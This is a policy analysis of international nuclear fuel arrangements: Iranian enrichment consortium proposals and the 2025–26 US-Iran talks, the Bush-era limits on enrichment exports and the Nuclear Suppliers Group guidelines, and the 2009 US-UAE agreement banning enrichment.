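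On 31 May Oman's foreign minister delivered a written American proposal to Tehran. It included a regional consortium, an idea Washington had taken from Oman, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*. The IAEA and the United States would monitor the enrichment. Iran would also temporarily limit enrichment to 3% and stop using its underground plants for an agreed period, according to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*. It could not develop more enrichment capacity than civilian needs required.

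| Proposal | Where the plant would stand | Who would run it | What Iran would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2005 | Iran | Iran, with foreign partners | Nothing |
| Russia, 2005–06 | Russia | Russia, with Iran as part-owner | Enrichment at home (only industrial-scale work in the March 2006 version) |
| Von Hippel and Mousavian, 2023 | Facilities in several member countries, or outside Iran in a later version | The members jointly, with Iranian technicians in the later version | Sole control of its programme, and enrichment at home in the later version |
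| Iran, May 2025 | Iran | Iran, with partners' staff on site | Enrichment above reactor grade |
| United States, May 2025 | Not specified, though Washington wanted it outside Iran | A group of countries, with IAEA and US monitoring | Underground enrichment at first, then reportedly all enrichment at home |

The American text did not say where the plant would be, and early press reports contradicted one another about whether Iran could keep enriching. On 3 June, *The New York Times* offered an explanation, reporting that Iran could enrich to low levels while its partners built plants in other countries, but would have to stop once those plants were running. Trump had written that the agreement would not allow any enrichment. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran "may warrant consideration" but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

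Negotiators reportedly discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf, an idea von Hippel had first suggested about a decade earlier. Iran was likely to insist on one of its own islands. The United States could then say that nobody was enriching on Iranian soil, while Iran could say that enrichment was taking place there. But Iranian forces could occupy an Iranian island about as easily as a site on the mainland.

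### What foreign partners could prevent

Nephew and Clawson, writing on 5 June 2025, called consortium plans "face-saving steps rather than cure-alls". Some Iranian commentators wanted to turn the plants at Natanz or Fordow over to international operators. Nephew and Clawson replied that any enrichment plant in Iran creates a possible route to a bomb, whoever runs it. They did not rule out a deal that left Iran some centrifuges, as the 2015 agreement had. But they wanted negotiators to set the number of centrifuges as if no consortium existed, keep Iran from receiving advanced centrifuge technology through its partners, and not relax any inspections. They also saw no commercial need for a consortium, because the region's nuclear programmes either had fuel contracts already or were too undeveloped to need more fuel.

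Supporters of a consortium expect Saudi and Emirati experts to add to what IAEA inspectors see, because both countries have strong reasons to watch Iran closely. Membership might also satisfy Saudi Arabia's wish to enrich, so that it would not build its own plant. Mousavian argued that talks had succeeded when the other side accepted Iran's right to enrich and failed when it did not. He also argued that denying Iran a right that other NPT members have "constitutes a national humiliation".

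Nephew and Clawson have the better argument about open breakout, since foreign staff could not stop Iran from seizing the plant. The supporters are more persuasive about secret diversion at a declared site, where foreign engineers would be hard to deceive. They are also right that saving face could be valuable if wounded pride is the main obstacle. But a plant outside Iran would reduce Iran's latent capability much more than one inside it, and Iran rejected that option.

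Later that June, during the talks, Israel attacked Iran and the United States joined in. American strikes on Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz halted enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). After the war, Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that a consortium was now the most compelling way forward. The destruction removed one difficulty, since Iran no longer had a working plant to close, but it gave Iran another reason to distrust the United States as a partner.

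### The offer of free fuel, February 2026

Talks resumed in early 2026 with Oman mediating. On 25 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Trump might accept "token" enrichment if Iran could prove that it would not lead to a weapon. The next day, Araghchi met the American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, in Geneva.

In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kelsey Davenport pieced together Iran's offer from officials who knew its contents. Iran would stop enriching for several years, then use a set number of advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium to as much as 20%, as fuel for the reactors it planned to build over the next decade. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, and would accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi said on 15 March that Iran had also offered to dilute its stock of 60% enriched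 uranium. Davenport thought the plan was too permissive to be an effective barrier to a weapon, but saw it as an opening bid that showed some flexibility.

The Americans offered free reactor fuel, and Iran refused it. American accounts differ considerably on the terms. Witkoff said on 3 March that Iran would have stopped enriching for ten years while the United States paid for its fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reported that unnamed officials had told reporters on 28 February that the offer was "free nuclear fuel forever". The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described a much larger Iranian concession than Witkoff did. According to Iran International, she said that Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently in return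 for fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil programme with American investment.

Witkoff said the Iranians rejected the offer of free fuel as "an assault on our dignity". He concluded from the refusal that "all they really wanted to do was enrich", because he thought Iran would have accepted the fuel if it only wanted to make medical isotopes in its research reactors.

Davenport found the refusal unsurprising. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under the NPT and had always rejected any agreement that required it to give up enrichment altogether. It also had little reason to trust the United States as guarantor, because Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it and had joined Israel's attack in June 2025 during negotiations. Supplying American fuel would require a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block. Davenport found no sign that Witkoff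 had raised the legal difficulties or the technical problem of fuelling a reactor built in Iran.

Iran had little need for the fuel itself. Its research reactor in Tehran uses 5 to 7 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year, and in May 2025 Iran had 45.5 kg ready in fuel assemblies, enough for seven or eight years. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, has contracts to fuel Iran's one working power reactor, at Bushehr, and two more reactors there, one under construction and one planned. In 2005 Iran agreed to send the working reactor's used fuel back to Russia.

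Iranian officials describe the country's enrichment as a necessary backup for the Russian fuel supply. On 13 June 2025 Iran had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to at most 5%, less than a third of what a reactor of Bushehr's size uses in a year. By the formula for separative work, producing all its enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg at 60%, took roughly 100,000 SWU, while a year's fuel takes 125,000. Even with enough uranium, Iran would have needed a factory that could make the right fuel assemblies. The backup would therefore have been of little use if the supply had suddenly stopped, though officials could argue that a larger programme would do better.

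The 60% uranium is stronger evidence for Witkoff's suspicion than Iran's refusal of the fuel. Neither Bushehr nor the Tehran reactor uses it, and it has already undergone about 98% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The stock contains enough uranium-235 for ten significant quantities. This suggests that Iran was hedging, whether it eventually wanted a bomb or something to trade for an end to sanctions.

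Iran's answer shows that cheap fuel alone was not enough to persuade it to stop enriching. But when the United States made this offer, Iran was under military threat, already had a supplier, and apparently received no detailed terms, so its answer is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a guarantee it trusted. Nephew and Clawson point out that the fuel bank in Kazakhstan hadn't persuaded Iran to turn off its centrifuges either. That is also weak evidence, since the IAEA was still pursuing questions about undeclared Iranian sites, and Iran would probably have failed the bank's safeguards test.

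### From location to duration, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. In talks in Islamabad that month, American negotiators sought a 20-year moratorium on enrichment and the removal of all highly enriched uranium, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say*. Iran offered to stop enriching for a "single digit" number of years and to dilute the uranium in Iran under monitoring.

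A suspension avoids the question of where to build a plant, at least until it ends. Iran would also give up less by suspending enrichment now than it would have before June 2025, because its plants are not operating. Iran's answer was close to the seven to nine years that Russia had suggested in 2006.

The gap narrowed for a time. On 15 May Trump said that "twenty years is enough" if Iran gave a real guarantee, according to Davenport and Rostampour (2026) in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*. By 14 June he was suggesting fifteen. Henry Sokolski, an American non-proliferation specialist, objected to letting Iran enrich even after a moratorium. In *Guest commentary*, he predicted that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Turkey and Egypt would then want the same, and recalled that Trump had once offered to have the Saudis enrich Iran's fuel. But Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium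 enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, see a contradiction between demanding zero enrichment from Iran and tolerating its spread elsewhere, and Iran can cite the American terms for Saudi Arabia as a precedent.

Iran's existing stockpile was a separate problem. In late May, Kazakhstan told the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that it was willing to take the near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The IAEA's fuel bank there holds only LEU, so Iran's material would have to be diluted first or stored elsewhere. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Davenport (2026) suggested diluting it in Iran and perhaps then sending it to the bank. Diluting the 60% stock to 4.5% with natural uranium would produce about 7 tonnes, a small addition to the bank's 90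 tonnes. Davenport also suggested that Iran use a suspension to explore regional fuel production, which would revive the consortium idea at a slower pace.

Iranian officials insisted that the uranium stay in the country. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly feared that sending it abroad would leave Iran more vulnerable to attack. If so, Iran was treating the stock as protection, and reactor fuel could not compensate for giving it up.

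On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Its text, published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), sets dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum treatment for Iran's uranium stockpile. It leaves enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days, and keeps Iran's nuclear programme unchanged until then. It does not mention a consortium. The next day Vice President JD Vance said the final deal would bar enrichment, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026).

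Fighting resumed about two weeks after the signing. American and Iranian teams still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, but Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that nuclear issues did not seem to be the focus. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

On 25 September, sources described an Iranian offer to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party (Harisi, 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). On 6 October, Vance asked for something "meaningful" on enrichment capacity. Al-Monitor could not tell whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step.

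In November both governments sent messages through Qatar. On 5 November a senior Iranian official said that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and war reparations (Reuters, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). The official gave no details of the proposal.

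Qatar had its own plan for starting nuclear talks, described on 6 November in the Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026). On the first day, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen funds, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second day, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks about the stockpile and the rest of the nuclear programme would follow. The inspectors' return would be important because Iran had kept them out of those sites since June 2025, and nobody outside the country could confirm how much of the uranium was still there.

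Neither side had moved much by the end of the month. On 11 November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported Iran's renewed refusal to send the material abroad, which contradicts the offer sources had described in September. By 21 November the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). This was a stricter demand than a suspension of fifteen or twenty years. Araghchi still thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible as part of a wider settlement, but he asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later.

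In remarks that Iranian state media published on 6 December, Araghchi said Iran had never left the negotiating table. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he wanted the United States either to meet the seven demands or to take confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks about the demands.

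## The 2004 US proposal to confine enrichment to states that already had it

On 11 February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that didn't already have them, and ensure a supply of reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Most other exporting governments rejected the ban. After seven years of argument, they instead adopted a list of conditions that a country could meet to buy the plants.

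### The test in the speech

A week after Khan's confession on Pakistani television, Bush argued in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004) that the NPT had a loophole that let countries such as North Korea and Iran make bomb material under cover of a civilian programme. He proposed that leading exporters offer "reliable access at reasonable cost" to reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell the technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning enrichment and reprocessing plants".

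The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal body of exporting governments, with 40 members at the time of the speech and 48 now. The main exporters formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used supplies that Canada and the United States had sold India for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and any member can block a change to them. Under the 2004 guidelines, members were expected only to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, to encourage shared ownership of any they sold, and to make buyers of enrichment plants promise not to enrich uranium above 20% without the seller's consent.

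Bush's test depended on whether a country had a plant, how big it was and whether it worked, but he named no countries and gave no minimum size. Read literally, his phrase "enrichment and reprocessing plants" also required a country to have both, yet Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium on a large scale and had no commercial reprocessing plant.

McGoldrick's 2011 survey of the world's plants, *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, gives a fair idea of which states qualified in 2004. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and China had large enrichment plants, so Bush's rule would have let an exporter sell centrifuges to China, for example. Japan had a large reprocessing plant but enriched little uranium. Argentina and Iran had only small enrichment plants, and Brazil had one for naval fuel but was still planning one for its power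 reactors. Canada, South Korea, Turkey and South Africa had none, so the rule would have barred sales to them, even though South Africa had once enriched uranium for its own bombs.

India and Pakistan, which had plants outside safeguards and had never joined the NPT, might have argued that they qualified under the February wording. In May an American official restated the criterion so that only NPT members in full compliance could qualify, according to USINFO (2004).

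### Yearly pauses and objections

In June 2004 Bush hosted the leaders of the G8, the group of large industrial powers that then included Russia. They endorsed some but not all of the proposals in Bush's speech (Kohlmeier, *G-8 Summit Advances Bush Proposals*, 2004). In the *G-8 Action Plan on Nonproliferation* (2004), they agreed that for one year it would be "prudent" not to begin new transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to additional states.

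The same document weakened both halves of Bush's proposal. It said that future exports should follow "criteria", which implied that some newcomers could eventually buy. It also promised new measures to give reliable access to fuel to all states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, without requiring them to renounce anything.

The G8 renewed the pause in 2005. By 2008 its members were willing to allow sales to new countries if the buyer could not copy the plant (G8, 2008). In 2009 the G8 governments agreed to apply a draft of the suppliers' new rules for a year without waiting for the whole group, and they extended this in 2010. The Hindu described the extension as a ban on sales to countries like India that had not signed the NPT. The G8 gave up little by making these promises, since McGoldrick knew of no supplier planning to sell such a plant to a newcomer.

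The negotiations in the Nuclear Suppliers Group were harder. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) traces them to 2001, when Russia sold India 57 tonnes of reactor fuel under an exception that other members thought applied only to safety emergencies. The United States feared that a supplier might use the same excuse to export something more sensitive, and suggested tighter rules. It lost interest in that argument once it wanted its own nuclear deal with India, but by then Khan's network had given it another reason to tighten the rules.

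In 2004 France responded to Bush's proposed ban by suggesting criteria for sales instead, which most members preferred. The United States opposed this approach until the spring of 2008, when it accepted it but asked for three further conditions. Suppliers would sell enrichment plants only as black boxes, would consider whether a sale might lead the buyer's neighbours to want plants too, and would not sell to countries that had promised not to have them. The last condition was aimed at North and South Korea, which had made such a promise to each other in 1992.

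| Country | Main objection | Result in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Black boxes would stop it from buying centrifuges and improving them | The rule covers only technology proven by the end of 2008, though newer designs come under it before anyone deploys a prototype |
| Argentina and Brazil | They had no Additional Protocol and did not want one | The guidelines accept a regional arrangement in the meantime |
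| South Africa | Membership of the NPT should be enough | The extra conditions stayed |
| Turkey | Suppliers might say it was in an unstable region | The guidelines do not mention regional stability, but suppliers may consider "any relevant factors" |
| South Korea | Its 1992 promise should not bar it from buying | The United States dropped the condition |
| Netherlands | States in good standing should not face further tests | Tests of the buyer's reasons and region disappeared from the text |

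By November 2008 members had a draft that most could accept. Turkey blocked it in 2009 and 2010, and by the spring of 2011 South Africa was the only country still opposed. The group reached agreement at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011.

### What a buyer has to show

The new text appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). It keeps the old appeal for restraint and adds that suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets at least six criteria:

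1. It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
2. The IAEA's board is not considering a report that it has seriously breached its safeguards agreement and is not demanding extra steps from it, and the agency is able to carry out safeguards there.
3. It follows the group's guidelines and has told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
4. It has signed an agreement with the supplier's government that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and any transfer to a third country.
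5. It has promised the supplier to protect the plant and material to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the international safety conventions.

Under a separate paragraph on inspection, the buyer should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement". Argentina and Brazil have such an arrangement, a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear material. McGoldrick points out that this arrangement is not equivalent to the Protocol, because the agency's inspectors have no comparable right to look for undeclared activities.

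Viski takes "pending this" to mean that the two countries should eventually adopt the Protocol. Within days, however, their joint agency announced that the suppliers had recognised its system as an alternative. The text sets no deadline, so the two countries can wait indefinitely if a supplier accepts their reading.

Further rules apply to the enrichment plant itself. Suppliers should seek a binding promise that neither the plant nor any other based on its technology will enrich uranium above 20%, and should, as far as possible, design the plant so that it can't. They should also avoid sharing the knowledge needed to design and make the enrichment machines.

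In its *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011), the White House welcomed the guidelines as limiting transfers to countries that met their obligations. But under the guidelines, all states that meet the criteria "are eligible" for enrichment technology, which is nearly the opposite of what Bush had wanted. McGoldrick had warned that the 2008 draft would let a supplier justify a sale by pointing out that the buyer met the criteria, which a supplier could not do under a plain appeal for restraint. Most countries interested in nuclear power would have qualified under that draft.

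The six criteria mostly concern a country's record and promises, so a government that wants a plant as a hedge could satisfy all of them. Suppliers can still refuse, because the guidelines let them weigh other factors "at their national discretion". Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2011, thought this gave exporters so much leeway that dropping the explicit tests of a buyer's reasons and region would make no practical difference. He may be right about cautious exporters, but one eager to sell can use the same discretion to ignore the buyer's reasons.

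No one can enforce the guidelines against a member. In 2011, France's foreign minister said they would not prevent France from selling this technology to India, although India fails the first criterion. In 2026, the United States departed from the guidelines in its agreement with Saudi Arabia.

### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

In 2006 the Bush administration tried to make renunciation more attractive through the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. A few "fuel-cycle states" would supply fuel to "reactor states", which had no enrichment or reprocessing plants. The suppliers would take back the used fuel for reprocessing or disposal.

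For many customers, a supplier's offer to take back used fuel would have been worth more than a promise of fresh fuel. They can already buy fresh fuel on a market that works well, but according to McGoldrick, no country had opened a permanent disposal site for used fuel as of 2011. A small country with one or two reactors may find it particularly hard to choose a site that its voters will accept. Sending the fuel back would also remove one argument for building a reprocessing plant, that reprocessing reduces the volume of waste.

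But the suppliers had the same trouble with their own voters. As of 2011, only Russia had offered to take used fuel back, and only if the fuel had come from Russia. France and Britain accepted foreign fuel for reprocessing but returned the waste. The United States was therefore asking countries to forgo enrichment in return for a take-back service that it could not yet provide itself.

The partnership's wording did as much harm as its lack of a reward. According to McGoldrick, developing countries and states without nuclear weapons saw the two labels as an open attempt to divide the nuclear world into unequal parts. American officials began to stress that they did not mean to infringe any country's sovereign rights. They said that forgoing plants was voluntary, and that a country with no enrichment or reprocessing plant at the time could use a fuel guarantee without renouncing the right to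 build one later.

Under this softer condition, a country with no plant could accept the guarantee, keep its legal position and start building centrifuges the following year, though it would presumably lose the guarantee. The change made the offer easier to accept, but the United States would get no lasting commitment in return. The US fuel reserve stayed closer to the original idea. McGoldrick reported in 2011 that a customer still had to "voluntarily refrain" from enriching and reprocessing at home.

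### A second dividing line

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV was part of what those members received in return. Bush proposed a second division by date, according to whether they had built a large enrichment plant by 2004. The day after the speech, RFE/RL (2004) predicted controversy because the proposal undercut a key provision of the treaty.

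Germany, the Netherlands and Japan would have kept their enrichment plants and could have bought more. Brazil had accepted the same ban on nuclear weapons but would have been excluded because it didn't have a qualifying plant by 2004. Neither Brazil nor Canada could have become eligible later by signing the Additional Protocol or improving its export controls.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, extended the complaint to fuel banks. In a 2009 statement to the IAEA's board, it rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear technology "on the grounds of its alleged 'sensitivity'". Some objectors plainly had commercial reasons. Canada, for example, mines a great deal of uranium and could earn more by enriching it before export. The Dutch objection is harder to explain that way, because the Netherlands already had a large plant and a ban would have protected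 it from competitors.

Defenders of a ban can answer that Article IV doesn't oblige anyone to sell centrifuges, so an exporter that declines to supply them leaves the buyer's right to nuclear energy intact. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, went further in 2004 and told NPT members that the treaty "provides no right to such sensitive nuclear technologies". McGoldrick thought this was perhaps the most provocative remark of the dispute.

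The modest version of the reply is sound but incomplete. Article IV also commits members to facilitate "the fullest exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. That commitment is too vague to require any particular sale, but it is in tension with an agreement among nearly all the sellers to refuse a whole class of customers permanently. The reply also doesn't address the other half of Bush's plan, which asked countries to renounce their own enrichment efforts in exchange for a fuel guarantee.

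In 2010 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state in the Obama administration, said that Bush's insistence had increased demand for these technologies by making the suppliers look like a cartel. That demand is hard to find, and McGoldrick observed a year later that very few countries without such plants had shown any real interest in getting one soon. The proposal seems instead to have made governments more determined to keep the option of building them. This matters less for proliferation than actual demand would, but it did make those governments suspicious of every later offer.

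### Whether refusal stops centrifuges

Bush's proposal would have stopped open sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, but newcomers were not getting the technology that way. Viski found no country that, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded, had acquired enrichment or reprocessing by openly buying it from a supplier. Countries that wanted the technology used smugglers, false export papers, dual-use goods or secret help from other governments. Recent open sales, such as Russian centrifuges for China, had gone to countries that could already enrich or reprocess.

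That record may mean that restraint was already working. In 1995 the United States learned that Russia's atomic energy minister had secretly agreed to supply Iran with a centrifuge plant. Under American pressure, Russia promised to limit its help to the Bushehr reactor. This stopped the sale of the plant, but Iran obtained centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network instead.

Kemp's finding that states can build simple centrifuges unaided raises a more basic objection. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp considers it misguided to believe that states outside a few advanced industrial countries must import the right equipment to develop nuclear arms. Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded, according to MIT News, that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the ones that succeeded. Kemp therefore suggests returning to institutions that deal with why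 states want weapons.

Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thought the argument deserved serious debate but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945. Two years before Kemp's article, Viski defended controls on the grounds that they make a bomb "one step harder" and force a government to spend more time and money. Glaser's timelines only partly support this, since they imply that a refusal of foreign help would delay a determined government by just a few years.

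The behaviour of the states that caused most alarm is some evidence against Kemp's argument. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all took foreign designs or parts, which suggests that they expected to do worse alone. Libya never built a full-scale plant even with Khan's help. A history of centrifuge programmes also covers only countries that started one, so it cannot show how many others decided against it because of the cost.

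Refusing to sell modern centrifuges also affects what kind of plant a country ends up with. Suppose a simple home-made centrifuge does 2 SWU of work a year, one-fiftieth as much as the best modern machine. A country would need about 2,700 of them to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year, but more than 60,000 to fuel a single large reactor, which would take only 1,250 modern machines. A government with only simple machines could still build a bomb, but would find it much harder to claim that its plant was for electricity. Refusal therefore does most to limit the latent capability of countries that would buy a plant but not build one, and much less to stop a government that has already decided it wants a weapon.

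## The 2009 UAE agreement and the attempt to make it a standard

In May 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. It was the first country to accept such an obligation in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and American officials hoped others would follow. Nine other partners without nuclear weapons have since brought cooperation agreements into force, but only Taiwan has accepted a binding ban.

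### What American law requires

American companies may not export reactors, critical reactor parts or fuel to a country until its government has a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The agreement sets the terms of trade but does not guarantee that any will take place. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for members of Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

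If the partner has no nuclear weapons, the agreement must include nine guarantees:

1. IAEA safeguards will apply permanently to the material and equipment that the United States supplies.
2. The partner has comprehensive IAEA safeguards on its nuclear activities.
3. It will not use anything supplied for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its exports back, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its safeguards agreement.
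5. The partner will not pass on material or classified data without US consent.
6. It will guard the material adequately.
7. It will get US approval before enriching or reprocessing the material, or anything produced with American equipment.
8. It will get US approval for the place where it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions will cover anything the partner builds or produces with sensitive American technology.

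The law does not require a partner to renounce enrichment. The partner needs American consent only for uranium that came from the United States or that it has used in American equipment. A country that bought an American reactor could still develop its own centrifuges and enrich uranium from its own mines without American consent.

A president may waive any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect unless Congress stops it. The president sends Congress the text and an assessment of the proliferation risks. Two committees have 30 days to consider them, and the whole Congress has another 60 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Long recesses don't count, so the review of the UAE agreement lasted from 21 May to 17 October 2009. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents normally need two-thirds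 of both chambers.

Congress has had more influence through separate laws. In 1985 it approved an agreement with China but blocked export licences until the president certified that China would use American exports only for peaceful purposes. It added conditions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and cooperation could not begin until 1998. A law for the 2020 fiscal year requires the president to send Congress a report justifying any first agreement with a country that does not apply the Additional Protocol, and then to wait 90 days. Once an agreement is in force, Congress has little formal say. Moore told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Congress then receives only a few notifications, and that it often approves agreements without complete information about the partner's nuclear facilities.

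### What the UAE promised

The Bush administration signed a first version of the UAE agreement on 15 January 2009, five days before it left office. According to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*, that version already allowed the United States to cancel the agreement if the UAE abandoned its policy of not enriching uranium. The Obama administration and the UAE then revised the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment. The White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains the version that Obama sent to Congress.

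Under Article 7, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", which means plants for enrichment, reprocessing, making heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. It also may not carry out any activity there that relates to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban applies regardless of who supplied the equipment or where the uranium came from, so it covers the home-built plant that an ordinary 123 agreement would allow. Because the ban is limited to the UAE's own territory, Article 7 would not stop the country from buying a share in an enrichment plant abroad, as Iran did with Eurodif.

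Under Article 12, the agreement does not affect either country's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The UAE could therefore say that it still had this right under the NPT and had chosen not to use it.

The inspection terms are in the Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the agreement. Before the United States would license any exports, the UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force, a condition no earlier 123 agreement contained. The UAE also had to give up its Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards rules for countries with very little nuclear material. Its Additional Protocol took effect in December 2010.

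If the UAE materially violates the ban, Article 13 lets the United States stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States must first consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, should try to give the UAE time to correct it. It must pay a fair market price for anything it takes back. In "exceptional circumstances", the United States can also require plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to leave the UAE, even if the UAE has done nothing wrong.

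The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, but the ban may last longer. Under Article 17, it continues after that date for as long as American nuclear material, equipment or components covered by the agreement, such as reactor parts, remain in the UAE, unless both governments agree that these are no longer usable.

In return for these unusual restrictions, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets a better agreement, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on "the possibility of amending" its own. This clause follows one in Egypt's 1981 agreement.

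As *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) notes, the clause allows the UAE to reopen talks on its restrictions. The UAE cannot remove them alone, because Article 14 requires both governments to agree to any amendment. The clause mainly makes it harder for Washington to give a neighbour a more lenient agreement, since it would then have to explain to the UAE why the UAE should remain under stricter rules. The agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 leaves a path to enrichment, which gives the UAE grounds to ask for new talks.

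### Why the UAE accepted

The UAE offered to renounce enrichment before the United States made it a legal obligation. In April 2008 it published a nuclear policy prepared over six months in consultation with the IAEA and eight governments, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008). According to *United Arab Emirates Peaceful Nuclear Energy Policy*, a summary by the country's reactor operator, Nawah, the government expected peak demand for electricity to pass 40,000 megawatts by 2020. It expected natural gas supplies to fall short and renewable energy to meet only 6–7% of the need. It chose nuclear power, with long-term contracts for foreign fuel instead of enrichment at home.

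The UAE also banned enrichment in its own law in October 2009, after it had signed the American agreement but two months before the agreement took effect. The UAE government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) prohibits anyone from designing, building, developing or operating an enrichment or reprocessing plant in the country. The UAE could repeal this law on its own, but lifting Article 7 of the agreement would require American consent.

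The UAE gave up very little by renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. It had no fuel cycle, and the US State Department found "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in the nuclear field. It planned four reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. At 125,000 SWU a year per 1,000 megawatts, they need about 700,000 SWU a year, roughly 1% of the world's 2022 enrichment capacity and an amount that a rich customer can easily buy.

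The promise was worth more to other countries, because an enrichment plant big enough for the UAE's four reactors could instead make about 130 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. The UAE gave up the option of a very large latent capability, although there is no sign that it had planned to acquire one.

The UAE also needed the agreement to buy its reactors, even though they were not American. In January 2010, within weeks of the agreement taking effect, it announced that the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) would build all four at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. According to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), the Korean design contains much American technology, and the American company Westinghouse was a key contractor. The United States could therefore set conditions on the sale.

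The UAE had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* reports that American forces used the UAE's Al Dhafra air base. It also says that in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth more than $19.4 billion, including what would be the first foreign sale of the THAAD missile defence system. The Obama administration added $8.8 billion in the next two years.

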